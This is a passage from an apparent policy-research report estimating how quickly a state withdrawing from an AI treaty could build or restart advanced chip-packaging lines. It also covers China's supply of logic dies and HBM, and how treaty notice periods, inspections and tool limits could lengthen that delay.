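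| Prepare the building | none | 3 / 8 / 12 | 12 / 17 / 30 | central figures from AP8 and AP7, others assumptions |
| Wait for tools (alongside building work) | none | 3 / 8 / 12 | 3 / 8 / 12 | low and central from waits reported at TSMC, high an assumption |
| Install tools | none | 2 / 3 / 6 | 2 / 3 / 6 | assumptions |
| Qualify the package | 0 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 2 / 4 / 8 | eight-week cycle and nine-week heat test |
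| First production cycle | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | Epoch AI's eight weeks |
| Improve yield | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 / 12 | 0 / 4 / 12 | assumed rounds of eight weeks each |
| Total | 3 / 6 / 14 | 9 / 21 / 40 | 18 / 30 / 58 | |

TSMC's converted display factory, AP8, provides a check on the central column. Excluding the time to improve yield, the central estimate for a conversion is 17 months, and AP8 probably took about 16. The estimate for the time from the arrival of tools to first output is nine months, and AP8 took about eight. The central estimate therefore assumes that the state works almost as fast as TSMC and then takes four more months to improve yield, which is optimistic for a state with no experience of 2.5D packaging.

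The low figures for qualification assume that the government starts volume production while the nine-week heat test is running, or skips the test if the line has already passed once. The high figure for a new line assumes that the first attempt fails and the engineers repeat the whole process. The high figure for yield assumes six consecutive rounds of adjustment, which a plant might need if it had to change three tools at once and test them separately.

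The low and high totals are less likely than the individual figures in them, because they require every step to go well or every step to go badly. Even the high column assumes that tools eventually arrive. If a state has no toolmakers of its own and nobody breaks the embargo, there is no upper limit on the time it would need.

The state would have an idle packaging line only if it ignored any duty to give up its chipmaking equipment, such as the one in Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, or if that duty did not cover packaging tools.

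Because the building work and the wait for tools overlap, late tools delay a converted factory more than a new one. In the central case for a converted factory, the building and the tools are both ready after eight months, so each extra month's wait for tools adds a month to the total. A new building takes 17 months, so the tools could arrive nine months later than expected without adding to the total. Training can also overlap with construction, provided the state has a laboratory or an older line where engineers can practise.

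The table assumes that interposers are available when the line needs them. A state that had to convert an old fab to make them, at the pace GlobalFoundries has planned, would wait 15 to 21 months for volume production. A converted assembly plant would need its first interposers after 11 months, once its tools were installed. Waiting for interposers could therefore add four to ten months, or less if the fab delivered trial wafers early. A chip designed to use polymer interposers would avoid this problem.

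### How stored parts reduce the loss

The formula in the first section gives output for a single month. Over a longer period, the state can also use parts that it made earlier or bought before it withdrew, so the number of finished chips by month t is

finished chips = the smallest, over all inputs i, of (stock of i + output of i up to month t) ÷ amount of i per chip

Suppose an accelerator needs one logic die and five HBM stacks. A state starts with 50,000 dies and 200,000 stacks, and in its first year it makes another 100,000 dies and 300,000 stacks. Its packaging line can package 120,000 accelerators that year. The state has enough dies for 150,000 accelerators but only enough memory for 100,000, so memory limits its output to 100,000.

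Unlike the other inputs, packaging capacity cannot be stored. If a line stands idle for a month because it has no dies, that month's capacity is lost. The formula should therefore count only packages for which the line had the parts on hand.

Logic dies can be stored until a packaging line is ready. Suppose a state makes 10,000 sets of dies and memory a month but can't package any for the first year. It then has 120,000 sets in storage. If its new line can complete 30,000 packages a month, it can package each month's 10,000 new sets plus 20,000 stored ones, which clears the backlog in six months. By month 18 the state has 180,000 accelerators, as many as if it had packaged every set from the start.

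The delay still matters because the 180,000 accelerators start work an average of six months late. If a slower line could complete only 10,000 packages a month, it would never reduce the store, and the state would remain 120,000 accelerators behind.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that this "die bank" sustained its production in 2024 and 2025 while SMIC was learning to make them. Dies are small and keep well, so a state planning to leave a treaty could stockpile them too if inspectors missed them.

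### Packaging 100,000 accelerators

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators is a useful test of scale. At the efficiency the MIRI team assumes, 100,000 H100s could do about 850 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Suppose the packaging line gets 12 good packages from each wafer. That is about what fits if an interposer measures four to five reticles and few packages fail. It is also what a plant would get from Hopper-size packages if 60 percent of them failed. The state then needs

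100,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 8,300 wafers

A line that processes 1,000 wafers a month would take 8.3 months to package them, and one that processes 5,000 would take 1.7.

The next table varies the assumptions. In its last three rows, the target is the computing power of 100,000 H100s instead of 100,000 chips. The performance figures for those rows come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. By that measure, an Ascend 910C has about 0.77 times the speed of an H100, the older 910B about 0.34 times, and Nvidia's B200 about 2.5 times.

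| Case | Good packages per wafer | Packages | Wafers | Months at 1,000 a month | Months at 5,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 12 | 100,000 | 8,300 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Hopper-size, 98% yield | 29.4 | 100,000 | 3,400 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Hopper-size, 50% yield | 15 | 100,000 | 6,700 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 5.5 reticles, 98% yield | 8.8 | 100,000 | 11,300 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 5.5 reticles, 50% yield | 4.5 | 100,000 | 22,200 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
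| Chips like the B200 | 12 | 40,000 | 3,300 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Chips like the 910C | 12 | 130,000 | 10,900 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Chips like the 910B | 12 | 297,000 | 24,800 | 24.8 | 5.0 |

The last three rows keep 12 packages per wafer so that only chip speed changes. A real 910B has a smaller package, so more would fit on each wafer and fewer wafers would be needed.

At the rate expected for the end of 2026, TSMC would package the 8,300 wafers for the base-case cluster in about two days. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia alone had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, about 100 times as many. A state that wanted one such cluster could package its chips on a line far smaller than any TSMC would now build.

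In the central case, startup takes up most of the time a converted factory needs. The factory would finish the 100,000 packages about 29 months after withdrawal at 1,000 wafers a month, or about 23 months at 5,000. The larger line needs roughly 200 to 250 machines instead of 40 to 50 and saves less than seven months. An idle line would start after six months, and the same increase in capacity would cut its total from 14 months to eight, so a larger line saves a greater share of the time for a state that can start quickly.

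These chips would also have to add substantially to the computing power the state already has. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rented about a million of these abroad through the cloud. The remaining 1.8 million or so were in China, so 100,000 more would increase the domestic total by less than 6 percent. A packaging delay would hold China back much more if the treaty had already removed most of the chips in China.

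### China's logic dies

China has much more capacity for logic dies than for the other parts of an accelerator. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They expected SMIC to need no more than 20,000 of those for Ascend dies. They calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if China had enough memory.

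Huawei was also building its own fabs, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review* reports that China aims to triple its AI chip output within a year. The forecasts could be wrong in either direction, because SMIC's yields are poor and not public, and newer figures for its advanced capacity are hard to find. But the forecasts would have to be too high by a factor of more than ten for logic to be scarcer than memory.

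A government could also move capacity from phones to AI. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors, but other Chinese phone companies still buy theirs from TSMC. An embargo would cut off those companies' supply, and the government would have to choose between phones and accelerators.

### China's memory

Until 2025, China's AI chips depended on imported HBM. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. They estimated that China had bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and expected the supply to run out around the end of 2025.

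After that, China would have to rely on Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest maker of ordinary memory chips. The same analysts expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. IFP reached a similar figure for China's total AI chip output using a different method. It estimated that a million imported H200s would provide about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026, which implies domestic production equivalent to about 250,000 H200s.

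Even two million stacks now looks optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that CXMT has started an early run of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, with mass production possible in 2027. Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, were testing samples. Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026) gives a yield of only 20 to 30 percent. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) relays a Reuters report that just over 20 percent of the output was usable. The two reports appeared within a day of each other and may rest on the same unnamed sources, and CXMT hasn't published a yield.

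Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. The main reason to doubt this is that Huawei uses memory that it designs itself and calls HBM, but doesn't say who makes it. If Huawei has a supplier that outsiders have missed, China's HBM output could be higher than these estimates.

CXMT has plenty of memory wafers. Its three fabs can each process around 100,000 a month. If a memory die is 11 mm square, about 500 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 25 percent, one wafer gives about 125 good dies, enough for 15 or 16 stacks of eight. The 100,000 H100-type accelerators need 500,000 stacks, or 32,000 wafers at that yield, which is about a tenth of what CXMT can process in a month.

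The shortage is in the later steps of HBM production. When Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote, CXMT had not built up the equipment to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, which needs etched vias, thin dies and precise bonding, much like an interposer package. JCET and Tongfu were preparing to do some of this stacking for CXMT. They would also be the obvious places for China to expand 2.5D packaging, so a government trying to move quickly would have to divide the same etchers, bonders and engineers between HBM and accelerator packages.

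### Comparing the bottlenecks in China

The table below shows how long China would take to supply each part for 100,000 Ascend 910Cs if its entire supply of that part went to them. Each chip needs two dies and eight memory stacks. About 80 dies fit on a wafer. The table is based on the assumptions that 40 percent of the dies work and that a packaging wafer yields 40 of the small interposers that Huawei apparently uses, enough for 20 chips.

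| Input | Needed for 100,000 910Cs | Chinese supply in 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | about 6,300 | 60,000 a month (forecast) | 3 days |
| Packaging wafers | 5,000 | 2,000–9,000 a month at SJ Semiconductor (estimate from revenue) | 2–11 weeks |
| HBM stacks | 800,000 | about 170,000 a month (forecast) | 5 months |

Huawei's past production supports the middle row. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025. That many chips would need about 2,700 packaging wafers a month at 20 chips to a wafer, which is within the range estimated from SJ Semiconductor's revenue. Chinese plants therefore probably had enough packaging capacity in 2025 for more than twice as many 910Cs as China's own memory production could support in 2026.

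Chinese firms make substrates, but it is unclear how many they could supply at the size and flatness that accelerators need. Testing capacity is easier to expand. If each package needs an hour on a tester and each tester runs for 600 hours a month, 50 testers could check 100,000 packages in a little over three months.

Packaging could replace memory as the main limit on China's AI chip production if CXMT improves. At the middle of its estimated capacity range, SJ Semiconductor could package about 1.1 million 910Cs a year, which would need 8.6 million HBM stacks. Once CXMT had the stacking equipment, it could make that many with about 15 percent of its current wafer output, even at a 25 percent yield. Most of China's new packaging plants won't open before the second half of 2028, so China could have more memory than its packaging lines can use for a year or more.

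### When packaging would run out first

The argument that packaging would be the limit is that AI chips already use nearly all of it, which leaves little for a government to divert from other products. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, cites figures that put the four largest AI chip designers' share in 2025 at about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. A government that needs more logic dies can therefore take them from phones and computers.

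Packaging has also held up production before. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), identifies packaging as a binding limit in 2023. Even in 2026, a shortage of CoWoS capacity reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's AI chip output from four million to three million.

A state with large stockpiles could also run short of packaging first. Stockpiles can grow quickly: China imported seven million HBM stacks in one month, enough for 1.4 million H100-type accelerators. If a state left the treaty with that much memory and enough dies to match, but had no packaging line, packaging would be the only thing it lacked to make the chips.

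The evidence that packaging would not hold up production is stronger for states that have no stockpile. CNAS cites SemiAnalysis' description of CoWoS as "tight but easing", while logic and memory had become the tighter limits. It also reports that a new advanced fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. A state starting without a logic fab could convert a display factory for packaging in 21 months and still be waiting for its first processor, so packaging would not add to the delay.

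The United States has advanced logic fabs but makes no HBM. According to Tom's Hardware, all HBM in production comes from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. If those three stayed in the treaty and stopped exports, American companies would lose access to CoWoS and run out of HBM. More packaging lines would then help only with chips that use other memory or HBM already in the country.

Packaging is therefore most likely to limit production in a state that has logic dies and memory but never had a CoWoS-class packaging line or had to give one up. In 2026, neither China nor the United States fits that description unless it has a large stock of HBM.

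### Could emergency spending beat these schedules?

A large state could pay for a packaging line without much strain, even at several times the normal price. Based on SJ Semiconductor's spending, a line that handles 5,000 wafers a month would cost roughly RMB 7 billion, or $1 billion. That is about a seventh of what SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's fab network to spend on foreign tools in 2024. The Chinese state closely supports that network, which aims to cover every step of the AI supply chain, including packaging.

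In the GATE model, the cost of expanding the supply of AI computing power faster than usual rises with roughly the fourth power of the pace, so doubling the pace would multiply that cost by 16, compared with four for ordinary factories and equipment. The exponent is the modellers' assumption, and they consider anything from 3 to 5 reasonable. The United States or China could afford even a sixteenfold increase on a $1 billion packaging line, so cost alone is a poor reason to expect a long delay.

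A withdrawing state might be unable to buy capacity even if it had the money. IFP reports that some customers offered double the usual price for advanced logic wafers in 2026, and CNAS found that long-term contracts had made some extra capacity unavailable at any price. A high bid moves one customer ahead of another without increasing the supply, and an embargo would exclude a withdrawing state altogether.

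Epoch AI's estimate is much larger. It estimates that an American national project could obtain computing power equal to about 27 million H100s, based on Nvidia's revenue and projections of spending that would happen anyway. Because this assumes an industry that is already growing, it is little help in judging how fast a government could replace a missing part of that industry.

The table below applies emergency spending to the central estimate for a converted factory. The shortened times are assumptions.

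| Step | Central estimate (months) | With emergency spending | How the time is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and tools | 8 | 4 | choose an empty plant, take tools from other factories |
| Installation | 3 | 2 | more crews working in shifts |
| Qualification | 4 | 2 | start production before the heat test ends |
| First production cycle | 2 | 2 | no saving |
| Yield | 4 | 2 | test several settings at once on duplicate machines |
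| Total | 21 | 12 | |

Without a stockpile of tools or an experienced team, a government could plan on about a year at best. Constructing a new building would be harder to speed up, since TSMC's crews were already working around the clock in 2026. If spending cut construction from 17 months to 12 and shortened the other steps as shown in the table, the total would fall from 30 months to 20.

Starting volume production before the heat test ends is more of a gamble than a way to save time, though the state could limit its losses if the chips failed the test by starting with a few hundred wafers.

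Even a well-funded state would gain experience more slowly than any other input. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan, about $8.6 billion, when it listed in Shanghai in July 2026. Three months later it still had the low yields described above. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports estimates from people familiar with the company that it was three to five years behind the leaders, and quotes a market analyst who called its HBM "unproven at scale". CXMT had yet to spend much of the new money, so this isn't a fair test of what the money can do. But CXMT was already a large and profitable memory maker with good engineers, and a state building its first 2.5D line might have neither the engineers nor a related product to learn from.

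Duplicate machines help raise yield only when engineers know what to vary. With enough machines, engineers can test ten oven temperatures in an eight-week cycle instead of one temperature. If the results show that the problem is the resin, they need another cycle to test a new resin, however many machines they have.

Spending would do more to reduce the risk of a long delay than to shorten the fastest route. Suppose a converted factory has a 50 percent chance of being ready within 21 months. If a government converts three, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one will be ready by then is about 88 percent. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since all three factories might be waiting for the same Japanese grinder or have the same trouble with a local substitute.

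## Could treaty terms lengthen the packaging delay?

Treaty terms could lengthen the packaging delay by almost a year if they removed packaging machines before a state left. Terms that only limited how many AI chips the machines made would add much less. A notice period adds time only if the state can't use it to build packaging capacity. Most published proposals deal with chip production in general, so applying them to packaging requires inference.

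### Notice periods

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, the same as the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. The team found no close precedent for that duty in earlier withdrawal clauses.

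Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is meant to let members leave quickly rather than to slow them down. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke also assumes that members have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. Four months would rank at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, so most require longer notice.

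The next table applies both periods to the central estimates from the previous section and gives the number of months between the end of the notice period and the first volume output.

| Starting point | State waits until notice ends | State works through 4 months' notice | State works through 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle qualified line | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Converted factory | 21 | 17 | 9 |
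| New building | 30 | 26 | 18 |

If the state can build during the notice period, a longer period doesn't delay its first chips. It only means more of the work happens while the state is still a member. However, the other members get more warning, which they can use to cut off supplies or prepare a response.

Under the MIRI team's draft, a state that has given notice of withdrawal is still bound by the rules on chip production. It could not buy bonders for AI chips without the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which would have to consider the risk of withdrawal. But the draft lets members sell each other equipment for other advanced chips without restriction, so the state could finish clean rooms, install power lines, buy grinders and plating tools for phone processors, and train engineers on permitted products. The draft also restricts research that advances the fabrication of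 AI chips or their components. This might stop the state from developing a new interposer process, but copying an established one might not count as an advance.

The wording of the duty to surrender equipment might also let a withdrawing state keep its packaging tools. The withdrawal article gives "advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment" as an example of what a state must hand over or disable, and the draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which seems to exclude interposers. The draft names packaging tools only under a different term, "AI chip manufacturing equipment", which the withdrawal article doesn't use. The article's general reference to assets that enable superintelligence could still cover them, but a state that wanted to keep its bonders could dispute that. Drafters could prevent this dispute by naming packaging tools in the withdrawal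 article.

Finke's agreement would limit the computing power used in training, so a member could build packaging lines at any time without giving notice. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to expire could use the remaining time to prepare, and a state planning to withdraw could do the same. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites reports that China prepared in a similar way, amassing chipmaking equipment and materials ahead of new controls it expected.

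The packaging delay therefore starts with the first useful preparation, which may be lawful and may come years before notice of withdrawal. In the central case, converting a factory takes 21 months, and a state that already has the building and all the tools when it leaves the treaty still needs 13 of them. If it has also installed the tools and used them for similar products, the remaining time is closer to the six months for an idle line.

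### How long others have to respond

Other members also need time to respond. Gan calls this the response window, and calculates it for a case in which a country secretly advances during a pause. The leading country's window is the time the follower would need to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the follower needs 12 months and the leader needs two to restart, the leader must discover the advance within ten months.

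As the first section explained, the window shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. To find out when it becomes too short, Gan compares two limits on monitoring. There must be enough of it to make cheating unattractive, but it must cost less than each country gains from cooperating. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a breakout that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. The strength of the temptation to cheat is then

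ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

Dividing this by the window gives the monitoring needed, expressed as the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a secret advance. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and one unit of monitoring costs it 27, so it will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056. The shortest workable window is therefore

0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below that level after 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting.

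These dates depend on assumptions and judgements, so they are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of cooperation and racing, the cost of monitoring and the leader's fixed 12-month window, and writes that no evidence guides the national values behind them. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The general result is firmer, because in this model the window must shrink whenever the follower's research capacity grows during the pause.

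An open withdrawal doesn't have to be detected, so the monitoring calculation no longer applies. The other members only have to choose a response and carry it out before the departing state gains a decisive advantage. A packaging delay could give them more time, but it can't be added directly to Gan's 12-month catch-up time, because the follower in that model already has chips and doesn't wait for new ones. Gan also tests rough equivalents of hardware restrictions. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time to 13.3 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. These effects are small because about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader.

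Most of a packaging delay would therefore matter only if the treaty had already removed the state's working chips. The model also suggests that production limits would stop the response window from shrinking if they kept every member's computing power constant.

### Declaring and inspecting packaging lines

Several proposals include inspections of chip factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could be present at chip factories at all times, as the START I nuclear treaty allowed at certain sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a hypothetical system in which factories report their chipmaking machines, and inspectors look for undeclared ones and monitor what passes through the gates. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and finds fab inspections in three, and production caps and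 controls on fab equipment in two others. None of the eight combines all of these measures, and none appears to mention counting bonders or interposer wafers.

Members could declare every packaging line that can join large dies to HBM, along with its machines, monthly capacity and products. This would show how much a state could make immediately after leaving. But the declarations would be useful only if someone could check them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with data centres, says inspectors need a reliable record of what should be on a site before they can confirm it is there. It also warns that people can fake inspections, citing the 2026 indictment of three men accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

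A CoWoS-class line can't run without bonders, so counting them could reveal preparations for millions of chips. But a count could not rule out a small programme, which needs very few. At the speed assumed earlier, one bonder places 250,000 pieces a month. The 12,000 H100s in the earlier example need 84,000 placements, so a single hidden bonder could do the work in ten days, or in a little over three months at a tenth of that speed. Ordinary packaging plants also own many similar machines.

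Interposer wafers are easier to relate to output, since each holds about 30 Hopper-size packages. Inspectors could compare the wafers and memory stacks that enter a plant with the packages that leave it. They would also have to examine the scrap, because the plant's owner could report good packages as failures and secretly keep them. A line that processes 5,000 wafers a month starts about 150,000 packages, so exaggerating the failure rate by five percentage points would hide 7,500 good packages a month. The MIRI team's draft has a rule that would help, because it treats broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

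Hidden stocks would be harder to find, because the 12,000 H100s need only about 410 interposer wafers, which fit in 17 standard 25-wafer carriers. A state could also switch to polymer interposers or silicon bridges, which inspectors would miss if they counted only silicon interposers. They would therefore need to count HBM stacks and finished packages as well.

Site inspections could show that someone is converting a factory to packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that monitoring advanced chip factories or halting their production is feasible because there are few of them, but it leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes watching for new fab construction. For packaging, the arrival of tools is a better sign than construction, because an ordinary clean room can have many uses. In the central case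 for a converted factory, volume output comes 13 months after the tools arrive, so an inspector who recognised them on arrival would give the other members about 13 months' warning.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Once the Executive Council orders one, the state must grant access within 24 hours. A site's owner could hardly remove 140 machines in that time, but could easily move a few boxes of wafers. Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year. The larger weakness is that the Council must agree unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own factories. Both countries would still have their intelligence agencies, and they might also hear from workers, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes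 and interviews as likely to be effective, including for claims about chip production.

### Limits on tools and capacity

Controls on tool sales delay a state only if it doesn't already have the tools. Unlike ordinary export controls, the MIRI team's draft also covers sales inside a country, so a Chinese toolmaker would need the Council's approval to sell an AI packaging tool to a Chinese plant. If it worked, this rule would limit the advantage China gets from having its own suppliers.

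Enforcement would again depend on where a machine goes after it is sold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls provide no way to check this. A manufacturer could buy a bonder for phone chips and later move it to an AI line. Drafters could define packaging tools by capabilities such as placement accuracy and maximum die size instead of by stated purpose, but many makers of ordinary chips would then need permission to buy equipment.

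*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes another general proposal, which is to give countries production quotas for high-performance chips and check them through audits and digital tracking. But a production quota doesn't limit capacity. Suppose a country is allowed to make 100,000 H100-size packages a year and has a line that can process 5,000 wafers a month. The line could fill the annual quota in 20 days and then make permitted products or stand idle. After withdrawal, the country could run the line at full capacity immediately. Counting the quota in packages would also encourage countries to make larger ones, which hold more processors and memory, so interposer area or computing power would be a better measure.

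The next table estimates how limits on packaging capacity itself would affect the delay. It uses the central figures from the previous section and assumes that the state still has experienced engineers, so it leaves out the four months for improving yield.

| Packaging capacity when the state leaves | Months to volume output |
|---|---|
| Line running under an output cap | none |
| Line idle and sealed | 6 |
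| Tools removed, clean room intact | 17 |
| Tools and building removed | 26 |

Seals would show whether anyone had used an idle machine, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do for nuclear material. They would not slow a state that was leaving openly, because the state could break them on the first day. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests checking satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a fab has shut down, but neither method would show whether the machines were still there.

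Removing the tools adds 11 months, more than any other step in the table. A state could recover some of that time by keeping similar machines in factories that make other products. The MIRI team's draft would allow this, because monitoring of a chip factory ends once inspectors are satisfied that its owner has closed or repurposed it. An owner could convert an AI packaging line to phone chips and keep most of the equipment. To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep track of the machines after monitoring of the factory ended.

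Members could also agree to put their packaging plants in other countries. Scher and colleagues mention moving key AI infrastructure abroad, where others could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. A state without packaging plants at home would need to build or convert one after leaving. However, Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that takes away too much of their sovereignty, and few governments would willingly give up a whole industry.

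### Civilian products and trade secrets

Strict limits on packaging would affect many products that the treaty allows. Server processors use silicon bridges, and some networking chips have HBM beside a large die. Packaging these products may require the same bonders, ovens and testers as packaging AI accelerators. A country could reasonably object to dismantling a line that packages chips for internet routers.

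The MIRI team replies that monitoring would have little effect on other products because inspectors can tell AI chips apart. Telling chips apart helps inspectors count them but does little to limit packaging capacity. A line that packages only permitted networking chips with HBM could switch to accelerators after withdrawal, once engineers had qualified the new package. To prevent some members from restarting quickly, the treaty would have to ration civilian packaging.

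Secrecy is a harder objection, because rivals could use information about a packaging company's yields, machine settings and customers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* acknowledges that inspecting chipmaking machines could disrupt production and raise stronger security concerns than inspecting finished chips. Gan's model leaves out these problems because it counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Under the MIRI team's draft, inspectors must protect sensitive information, but the coalition's technical body must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China. TSMC might therefore have to trust the Chinese government with details of its factories, and SJ Semiconductor might have to trust the US government with details of its own.

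Inspecting only what crosses the factory's boundary would reveal less. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. AI chips are much easier to hide. If a package measures 60 by 60 by 5 mm, 12,000 of them take up about 0.2 cubic metres before packing, so inspectors would have to check small boxes as well as lorries. Inspectors could still calculate the factory's yield if they counted both the parts going in and the packages coming out.

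Some technical proposals aim to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the data behind it. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust to process confidential information in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They expect that serious work could make this practical within a few years, but they designed it to check computations in data centres. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues deal more directly with factories in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026). They suggest that neutral inspectors and privacy-preserving data sharing could overcome the industry's secrecy, though their aim is to confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip.

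A packaging plant could use the same approach by sending encrypted bonder records to a trusted computer, which would report only whether the number of placements matched the declared output. The plant's yields and settings would stay private. But the computer could not verify that the records were genuine, so inspectors would still need tamper-proof counters on the machines and a way to find undeclared machines.
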